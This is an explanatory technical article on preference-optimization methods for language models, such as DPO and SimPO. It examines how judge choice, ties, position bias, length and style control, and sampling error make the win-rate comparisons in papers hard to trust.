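# Reporting practices that make comparisons of alignment methods hard to trust

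## How papers compare preference-optimization methods

Preference optimization means training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred to the other. Developers use it late in training a chat assistant, when the model can already follow instructions, to push it towards responses people like. Researchers have proposed many methods since 2023. A paper that introduces a new one usually has a table in which it beats the older ones. The scores usually come from another language model, the judge, which compares or grades responses. To understand such a table, readers need to know something about the training and the few benchmarks the field settled on in 2024.

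### From example responses to preference pairs

After pre-training, a model can reliably do little besides continue text. Developers first turn it into an SFT model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training it to imitate good responses to example prompts. Good examples are expensive, though, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one. The next stage therefore uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l* (*w* and *l* stand for "win" and "lose").

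To learn from such choices, a training method needs some rule that connects the quality of two responses to the probability that a person prefers one of them. Most methods borrow the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength score, here called the reward *r*:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If one response has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, the first wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Rewards of 11 and 10 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings use the same model on another scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that preference optimization raised one 4-billion-parameter model 176 Elo points above its SFT model, equivalent to a 73.3%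 chance of winning a comparison. A single score per response cannot represent preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as Tsai, Nanda and colleagues note in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026).

### Reward models, PPO and DPO

Before 2023 the standard route had two more stages after SFT. Developers fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, by adjusting it until the Bradley-Terry formula gave high probability to the choices in the data. Then they had the language model write responses, scored them with the reward model, and changed the language model so that the scores rose. A reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it has seen, so the objective includes a penalty for straying:

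$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and beta (β) sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. They typically use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which keeps sampling new responses throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called the whole procedure complex and often unstable, and proposed a way to avoid it.

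Their method, DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. For any reward function, the model that maximizes the objective above has a known form: take the probabilities of the frozen model, multiply each by exp(*r*/β), and rescale so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

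where *Z(x)* is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. Bradley-Terry only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, however, and *Z(x)* is identical in both, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that developers can minimize with ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \rho_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

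𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y* after prompt *x*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The ratios ρ_w and ρ_l are therefore the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability.

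A smaller beta lets the model move further from its starting point. At the first step the two copies are identical, so the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. With beta at 0.1, the expression becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss drops to 0.31. With beta at 0.01, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.64, so the pressure to keep moving stays high. The update also gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

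DPO became the usual rival method, and a family of variants followed. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, set out the losses of nine methods side by side. Four of them come up again and again:

- IPO uses a squared error that pulls the gap between chosen and rejected responses towards a fixed target, where DPO always gains a little from a wider gap.
- KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, so it needs no pairs.
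- ORPO does without the frozen copy and adds a term based on odds ratios to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues themselves, also drops the frozen copy. It takes the average log-probability per token as the reward and asks the chosen response to win by a set margin, gamma.

SimPO also has a beta, but its loss has no frozen reference model, so beta only scales the reward and its values can't be meaningfully compared with DPO's. Good values for SimPO lie between 2.0 and 2.5, while Meng and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

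### The three chat benchmarks of 2024

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers compare the trained models by having a judge assess their responses to a fixed list of prompts. Meng and colleagues used the three most popular benchmarks at the time.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Comparison model | Judge | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
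| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Rating from 1 to 10 |

"GPT-4 Turbo" in this table means gpt-4-1106-preview. On AlpacaEval 2, this model generated the baseline responses and also judges them against the trained model's responses. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's response is judged better, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the advantage that longer responses tend to have. Arena-Hard works the same way with harder, mostly technical queries. According to the copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, these queries come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on model responses.

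In MT-Bench, the judge grades each response in a short multi-turn conversation without comparing it to another model's, and the score is the average grade. Meng and colleagues found that the benchmark separates methods poorly. On one of their four set-ups, GPT-4 Turbo gave all nine trained models scores between 5.4 and 6.0. Because of this poor separation, headline claims tend to rest on the other two benchmarks.

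### Judges and benchmarks in 2026

OpenAI has since retired the models behind these set-ups. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-0314. It lists both that date and 23 October 2026 for gpt-4-1106-preview, and both have passed. Losing a comparison model does limited damage because anyone can reuse its saved responses. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* mentions a download of pre-generated answers for Arena-Hard. Losing a judge is a bigger problem because each newly trained model needs new verdicts.

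Some papers from early 2026 still used the older setup. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) kept the 2024 judge, both comparison models and SimPO's temperatures. In May, *ξ-DPO* (2026) still used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and comparison model on AlpacaEval. Other papers changed the judge but kept the old comparison models. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as the judge on all three benchmarks to save money, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used the same judge on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo's responses as the baseline.

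Changing the judge changes the scores a great deal. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for part of their AlpacaEval 2 tests and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, for part. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no further training, has a length-controlled win rate of 26.0 under the first judge and 45.8 under the second. The order of the methods also changed. Under GPT-4 Turbo, their reproduction of SimPO scored 51.9 and their own method 49.0, while under Llama 3.3 70B the scores were 60.8 and 63.2. Li and Xu estimate the random error at about 2.5 points either way and treat the two methods as comparable, which seems right.

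In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) rescored the Llama-3-Base models that Meng and colleagues had released, using Arena-Hard v0.1 with GPT-4.1 as judge. In 2024, the SFT model had scored 3.3, DPO 15.9 and SimPO 23.4. In the new run, the SFT model scored 26.4, SimPO 20.1 and DPO 16.3, and all eight preference-optimized models scored below the SFT model. The judge alone seems unlikely to explain why the SFT model gained 23 points while DPO barely changed; some other difference, perhaps in how the prompts were formatted, may be involved. Qu and colleagues concluded that old and new results may not be directly comparable, and left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation.

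Papers now also use many different comparison models. Arena-Hard has a version 2.0, with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. *SLIME* (2026) found the default opponent, o3-mini, too strong for its 4-billion-parameter models and used responses from a small Gemma model instead. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the opponent. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares each model with its own starting point before training, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge. Tsai and colleagues, whose experiments date from 2024, used GPT-4o as judge and both GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 as opponents. The AlpacaEval results all appear under that name or a similar one, but they are not directly comparable with one another.

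Mahadik and colleagues avoided the retirement problem by using two open-weight models as judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, which no provider can shut down. The two judges ranked nine DPO configurations almost identically for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters (rank correlations of 0.90 or more), but at 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead compares methods on mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, where answers can be checked. Researchers who switched to GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o will soon have to switch again, because OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027.

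### From a trained model to a table entry

The main results table in *SimPO* covers four set-ups, with ten models in each and five scores per model, for a total of 200 numbers. In the Mistral-Base set-up, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO.

Both start from Mistral 7B, a pre-trained model with seven billion parameters. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned it on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations, to produce an SFT model that scores 8.4. They then trained a separate copy with each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of seventeen models. The preferred responses were chosen using ratings from GPT-4, so one model from the GPT-4 family labelled the training data and another later judged the result. For every method, the researchers tried several learning rates and several values of settings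 such as beta, and reported the best performance. SimPO ended up with a beta of 2.0, a gamma of 1.6 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Next, each trained model wrote responses to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. GPT-4 Turbo compared every response with its own earlier response to the same prompt. Averaged over the prompts, the raw win rate came to 20.8% for SimPO and 12.5% for DPO, the equivalent of about 167 and 101 wins. SimPO's responses were also 26% longer on average. The length adjustment moved the two figures to 21.5 and 15.1, and those went into the table, where by convention the highest number in a column appears in bold. (An appendix to the same paper has 21.4 for the SimPO entry, presumably a rounding matter.)

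At nearly every step Meng and colleagues could have made another reasonable choice, and several of these choices affect how large SimPO's lead looks:

- Which win rate to put first. SimPO leads DPO by 6.4 points on the length-controlled rate and by 8.3 on the raw one.
- How to show uncertainty. The main table has no error margins; the appendix gives standard deviations of 1.2 points for SimPO and 1.0 for DPO.
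- Which comparison model to use. GPT-4 Turbo is so much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model that it wins roughly four comparisons in five even against SimPO.
- How widely to search for good settings for DPO and the other rival methods.
- How to generate. The temperature is 0.7 here, 0.5 for the other Mistral set-up and 0.9 for both Llama 3 set-ups.
- Which rivals to include, and which one to measure the gain against. R-DPO, a variant that penalizes length, scored 17.4, and against it the lead shrinks to 4.1 points.
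- Which number to put in the abstract. The 6.4 points are the largest of the four length-controlled leads over DPO, which range down to 3.8, and the abstract gives them as "up to 6.4 points".
- Whether to ask people. Human raters had no part in the 21.5 or the 15.1.

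## What a win rate measures

The raw win rates of SimPO and DPO in the last example are averages of 805 judge verdicts. Behind each of them stands a quantity that nobody can compute exactly:

$$W(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y_0\mid x)\big]$$

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the comparison model, and *P* is the probability that the judge prefers the trained model's response. The formula averages *P* over all the prompts of interest and every response that each model might write to them. AlpacaEval estimates this average using one response from each model to each of its prompts and one verdict per pair of responses.

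A model compared with itself should score 50%, and swapping the two models should turn a score of *W* into 100 − *W*. How a benchmark treats ties partly determines whether its reported win rates have these properties.

### Ties

Suppose models A and B each face the same comparison model on 100 prompts.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties dropped | Ties halved | Ties as losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
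| A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| B | 55 | 4 | 41 | 57.3% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

Suppose model A wins 30% of its comparisons with a baseline, ties 50% and loses 20%, while model B wins 55%, ties 4% and loses 41%. A's win rate is 2.7 points higher than B's if researchers drop ties, 2 points lower if they count each tie as half a win, and 25 points lower if they count ties as losses. When ties count as losses, the scores of A and the baseline also don't add up to 100%, since A gets 30% and the baseline gets 20%. Dropping ties avoids this problem but makes differences look larger, because it moves scores away from 50%. Researchers usually count a tie as half a win, but a reader who sees only "55%" still can't tell whether the model won about half the time or mostly tied.

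Some benchmarks force the judge to pick a winner. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices give no information about how many ties there would otherwise have been. A forced-choice score of 60% could come from a model with 60 wins and 40 losses, or equally from model A if the judge splits the tied pairs in the same ratio as the rest.

Many ties are also just a result of rounding. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges grade each response from 1 to 9 and took the most likely grade. GPT-4o gave both responses the same grade in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. But a judge also assigns some probability to the other eight grades. When Wang and colleagues averaged all nine grades, weighted by probability, the response that the human labels preferred had the higher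 average in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's.

### Graded preferences and hard votes

AlpacaEval's judge returns a probability between 0 and 1 that the trained model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Other benchmarks record a hard vote. The two methods can differ even on which model is ahead. If the judge gives a model probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 on three prompts, the model wins two votes out of three, or 67%, but its graded win rate is 38%.

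Arena-Hard's judge picks one of five levels, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. As Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, a heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The resulting "win rate" is therefore not simply the share of prompts won.

Graded preferences also depend on how researchers prompt the judge. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason in writing before naming a winner, its probabilities moved almost entirely to 0 or 1, which made its graded preferences nearly the same as hard votes. The average spread of its judgments on one dataset fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

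### Position bias

A judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it reads the two responses, an effect called position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Reversing the order produced an inconsistent verdict in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

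Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible because none of five newer or larger judges favored one position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But this was an easy test, because it used pairs of *identical* responses and allowed ties, so a judge only had to detect that the texts were the same. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when two different responses are close in quality. Soumik's measure would also miss a judge whose verdicts change at random when the order is swapped, since that judge is inconsistent without favoring either position. The result is encouraging for strong judges, but it doesn't show that order no longer matters for close calls, which are common when researchers compare similar models.

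Judging every pair in both orders makes it possible to separate position bias from quality, because the bias changes sign when the order is reversed. In the model of Zhang, Meng and colleagues, the log-odds that a response wins are *q* + *b* when it comes first and *q* − *b* when it comes second, where *q* is the difference in quality and *b* is the bias. The average of the two log-odds is *q*, and half their difference is *b*. Neither can be recovered from one order alone.

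Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer a response with probability 0.60, so that *q* is about 0.41. A judge with a position bias *b* of 0.5 would give the response a probability of 0.71 in first place and 0.48 in second. The average, 0.59, is nearly right. Hard votes lose this information because the response wins once and loses once, which is a tie on most benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that the difference can be large for a weak judge. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with human labels 56.7% of the time when they combined its two votes, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before picking a winner.

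Arena-Hard judges each pair of responses in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments for 500 prompts. AlpacaEval picks one order at random, which takes half as many judgments and cancels position bias on average but adds some noise. Neither approach recovers the verdicts a better judge would have given. If a judge's verdict flipped with the order on three quarters of the hard pairs, a model that won all the other hard pairs would still score only 62.5% on them. Position bias therefore pulls every model's win rate towards 50% and makes real differences between methods look smaller.

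### Length control step by step

Judges also tend to favor longer responses, and changing the order in which responses are shown doesn't correct for this. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible, then compared the results with its ordinary responses. The concise responses had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed ones 64.3%.

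Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' responses were equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from three terms:

$$q(m \text{ beats } b\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

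In this formula, *m* is the trained model, *b* is the comparison model, and Δ_x is the difference in length between their responses to prompt *x*. The model term captures general strength. In the length term, φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length, and tanh flattens out, so a response three standard deviations longer gains hardly more than one that is two standard deviations longer. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the comparison model than others.

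The calculation goes as follows:

1. Estimate the difficulty γ_x of each prompt once, using all the models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and keep these values fixed.
2. For each new model, fit the remaining coefficients to the judge's 805 preferences. Because each model has its own fit, adding one doesn't change the scores of the others.
3. Set the length term to zero, compute the predicted probability for every prompt, and average:

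$$W^{\mathrm{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

For instance, a model might have a model term of −1.2, a φ of 0.8 and an instruction term of zero. On a prompt where its response is one standard deviation longer than the comparison model's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the regression predicts a 36% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 23%. The adjustment depends on how the response's length differs from the comparison model's, not the rival method's. SimPO's figure could therefore rise slightly, from 20.8 to 21.5, even though its responses were longer than DPO's.

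The method reduces the effect of length on win rates. GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under the two instructions ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without it and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with user votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the method can be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where they were good and about as long as the opponent's, so that the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ, which is part of the published method, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

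### When the two win rates disagree

Length control can change which method wins. Meng and colleagues tested CPO, a variant of DPO that drops the frozen copy and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their Mistral-Instruct set-up, CPO beats DPO by 3.9 points on the raw win rate but loses to it by 3.0 points on the length-controlled one. CPO's responses are on average about 50% longer than SimPO's. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report two more reversals in *AlphaDPO*, a paper on a method that adjusts SimPO's margin for each preference pair.

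| Set-up | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Instruct | CPO | 28.8 | 23.8 |
| | DPO | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | DPO | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| | SimPO | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | DPO | 66.9 | 70.4 |
| | AlphaDPO | 66.1 | 73.4 |

The raw win rates in the Llama and Gemma set-ups differ by only about a point, so chance could explain the gaps. But a paper that reported only raw win rates would have ranked DPO above both newer methods.

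The length-controlled win rate may not always be the better figure, because a longer response may contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. Controlling for length can discount some useful information along with the padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want to compare models as if their responses were equally long. That seems reasonable for most comparisons of training methods, since developers can easily make a model wordier without a new method. It would still be best to report both the raw and length-controlled win rates, along with the average response lengths.

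### Biases that length control leaves

The regression removes only the bias that its length term can explain. Dubois and colleagues say that other biases remain, including a preference for responses with lists and judges' preference for their own output.

Formatting may now matter more than length. Soumik gave five judges pairs with the same content, once in plain prose and once in markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Judges also differed on length. Llama 3.3 70B preferred longer responses (0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12). A length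 correction fitted to one judge's verdicts therefore shouldn't be applied to another's.

Li and colleagues extend the regression approach to Arena-Hard, controlling for headings, bold text and lists as well as length. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its ordinary score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8. Style control can also change which method ranks higher. In Wu and colleagues' Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 results on Arena-Hard, AlphaDPO scores 35.7 to IPO's 34.9 without style control, but 30.8 to IPO's 31.1 with it.

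Such corrections do not make a judge detect mistakes. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, changed one important fact in every response of a strong model and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results on Arena-Hard. The model's score fell by 13%. When they instead had the responses rewritten sarcastically, with the factual claims intact, the score fell by 96%. The drop for sarcasm was about seven times as large as the drop for factual errors, and few people would weigh the two that way.

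### The case for win rates

Win rates have all these problems, but Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that they are the only suitable way to score a model when only preference data is available. They set two conditions that any score for a model must satisfy.

Preference consistency concerns the simplest case, with one prompt, one response from the model and one from its opponent. It requires only that the score be a strictly increasing function *h* of the probability that the model's response is preferred.

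Prevalence consistency requires the score to weight responses by how often they occur. If a model behaves like model 1 in 30% of cases and like model 2 in 70%, its score must be 0.3 times model 1's score plus 0.7 times model 2's score. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Together these conditions almost fully determine the score. Any model is a mixture of models that each always give one fixed response. Opponents are mixtures of the same kind, and a set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts. Prevalence consistency therefore makes the overall score an average over the simple cases, where one fixed response is compared with another on a single prompt. Preference consistency makes the score in each simple case *h* of the preference probability, so the overall score is the formula at the start of this section with *h* applied to *P*. When *h* is the identity function,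 this is the ordinary win rate.

This rules out some measures that researchers use. One is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in a fixed dataset for which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. It can reward a model for ranking responses that it would never write. Another is the DPO loss. Training can lower the loss and the win rate at the same time, for example by making bad responses outside the dataset more likely.

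The theorem doesn't determine which *h* to use, though, and that choice can decide the winner. Suppose model C beats the comparison model with probability 0.70 on every prompt, while model D does so with probability 0.99 on half of the prompts and 0.35 on the other half. C has the higher ordinary win rate, 70% against 67%. If *h* is the log-odds, which corresponds to comparing average rewards under the Bradley-Terry model, D scores higher, 1.99 against 0.85. The theorem also doesn't determine which comparison model to use, and that choice can change the ranking too.

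A more serious limitation is that the argument takes the prompts and preferences as given. In their own experiments, Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge, relabelled the training data with its verdicts, and used the same judge to evaluate the results, so the judge's preferences were correct by construction. When a benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo as a stand-in for people, nothing guarantees that the judge's preferences are correct. The theorem then supports the win rate as a summary of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences on 805 prompts, but researchers need human labels or other outside evidence to determine whether those are the preferences that matter.

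Feuer and colleagues found that across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Eight models is a small sample, and a test of knowledge needn't agree with a test of what people like. Still, a higher win rate is weak evidence that a model is more accurate. The researchers also found that replacing Arena-Hard's technical questions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums hardly changed the ranking. That could mean that the choice of prompts matters little, or that the judge mostly responds to each model's style, which is similar across topics.

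Length-controlled win rates violate preference consistency, because two models with the same chance of winning can get different scores if one writes longer responses. This is deliberate, since researchers adjust for length because they don't trust the judge's unadjusted preferences. But they can't then cite Zhang and Ranganath's theorem to support the length-controlled win rate, which most of these papers report first.

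### What an average of wins hides

Even with perfect preferences, a win rate would ignore the size of each win, which developers care about. A slightly better phrase and a corrected medical error both count as one win. Graded preferences only partly help, because they record how sure the judge is that one response is better, and a judge can be very sure of a trivial difference.

Rare harms barely affect a win rate. A model that gave dangerous advice on 8 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would lose at most one percentage point, and narrow wins on a few other prompts would offset that. It could lose nothing if the judge preferred the dangerous responses for their style. A safety test aimed at such prompts would find the problem. Running one is compatible with Zhang and Ranganath's argument, because the test adds information that preference data lacks.

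Because of prevalence consistency, a win rate doesn't reward diversity either. A model that always tells the same joke gets the same score as one that chooses among a hundred equally good jokes, and one response per prompt isn't enough to distinguish them. Where tastes differ, variety can lower the score. Suppose 60% of users prefer a brief answer and 40% prefer a chatty one, and the comparison model is always chatty. A model that is always brief wins 60% of the time. One that is brief half the time and equally chatty the other half wins 55%, so training for win rate favors the model that never gives the 40% the chatty answers they prefer.

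## Sampling error, training seeds and selecting the best result

AlpacaEval estimates a single trained model's win rate from one response and one verdict per prompt. If researchers repeated the whole experiment, including training, the score would change, and a lead of a point or two could disappear. Most reported error bars cover only part of this variation.

### Four sources of variation

A score depends on which prompts are in the benchmark, which responses the model happens to write, and which verdicts the judge happens to return. It also depends on the training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples.

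| Source | What could have turned out differently | Covered by a standard error computed over prompts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Another 805 prompts might suit the model better or worse | Yes |
| Sampled responses | The model could write a better or worse response to the same prompt | Yes |
| Judge verdicts | The same judge could give the same pair another verdict | Yes |
| Training seed | The same method and data could produce another model | No |

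The usual standard error is calculated from the spread of the 805 per-prompt scores. Each score depends on its own randomly sampled response and its own verdict, so the spread reflects the first three sources together. A training seed, however, affects all the responses. If an unlucky run makes a model slightly worse on every prompt, its average falls, but the spread and therefore the standard error stay the same.

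The standard error also leaves out any consistent bias in the judge, and rerunning one judge can't show how another would have decided. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time over repeated trials at temperature 1, but with each other only 76% of the time.

### Rerunning the judge

Setting a judge's temperature to zero doesn't make its verdicts repeatable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same responses from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini three times, on 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between any two runs. The changes mostly cancelled out, with 56 prompts moving towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini between the first two runs. About 43% of tied prompts changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those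 where the judge had a strong preference.

Even a one-point change can affect a model's rank when many models have similar scores. In Yorke's three runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran several judges ten times each and found fewer changed verdicts than Yorke did. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, about 5% of verdicts flipped on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only 0.13% flipped on Arena-Hard. Yorke's figure is probably higher partly because the two models compared were so closely matched. Gemini's flips never changed which of the ten models were in the top few, but Ayyagari could not statistically separate the models in four to six of the nine adjacent pairs in the ranking, and traced this mainly to the limited number of prompts. Adding prompts would therefore do more to settle the order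 than rerunning the judge.

### The standard error of a win rate

For *N* prompts with scores *s*₁ to *s*_N and an average of *W*, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-W)^2}$$

If every score is 0 or 1, the standard error simplifies to √(*W*(1 − *W*)/*N*). A win rate of 41% on 805 prompts then has a standard error of 1.7 points. AlpacaEval's graded preferences are less spread out than 0-or-1 scores, so its standard errors are somewhat smaller. In about 95% of samples, the measured win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the win rate an unlimited sample would give.

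*AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the papers that report such errors. Its method, which is different from AlphaDPO, generalizes SimPO by adding a setting, alpha, that changes the shape of the reward function. The detailed results give errors of around 1.4 points for the raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in a column labelled as a standard deviation. These must be standard errors, because the standard deviation of the individual scores would be about 40 points. The 1.2 and 1.0 points that Meng and colleagues give for SimPO and DPO in the Mistral-Base set-up must also be standard errors.

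If two win rates came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives the following for AlphaPO's lead over SimPO:

| Set-up | AlphaPO | SimPO | Lead | Standard error of lead | Lead in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Instruct | 34.12 ± 1.40 | 31.12 ± 1.37 | 3.00 | 1.96 | 1.5 |
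| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.97 ± 1.45 | 36.90 ± 1.42 | 4.07 | 2.03 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (ArmoRM) | 47.64 ± 1.47 | 46.54 ± 1.47 | 1.10 | 2.08 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 65.89 ± 1.41 | 67.36 ± 1.37 | −1.47 | 1.97 | −0.7 |

The two Llama set-ups used different reward models to pick the chosen and rejected responses for training, PairRM in one and ArmoRM in the other. With PairRM, the lead is two standard errors. If the two trained models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4.5% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 5%. With ArmoRM, the p-value is about 60%, so the data provide almost no evidence that one model is better than the other.

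Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that checking whether two error bars overlap, as readers often do, doesn't reliably show whether the difference is significant. In the PairRM set-up, the 95% intervals for AlphaPO (38.1 to 43.8) and SimPO (34.1 to 39.7) overlap, yet the difference is barely significant.

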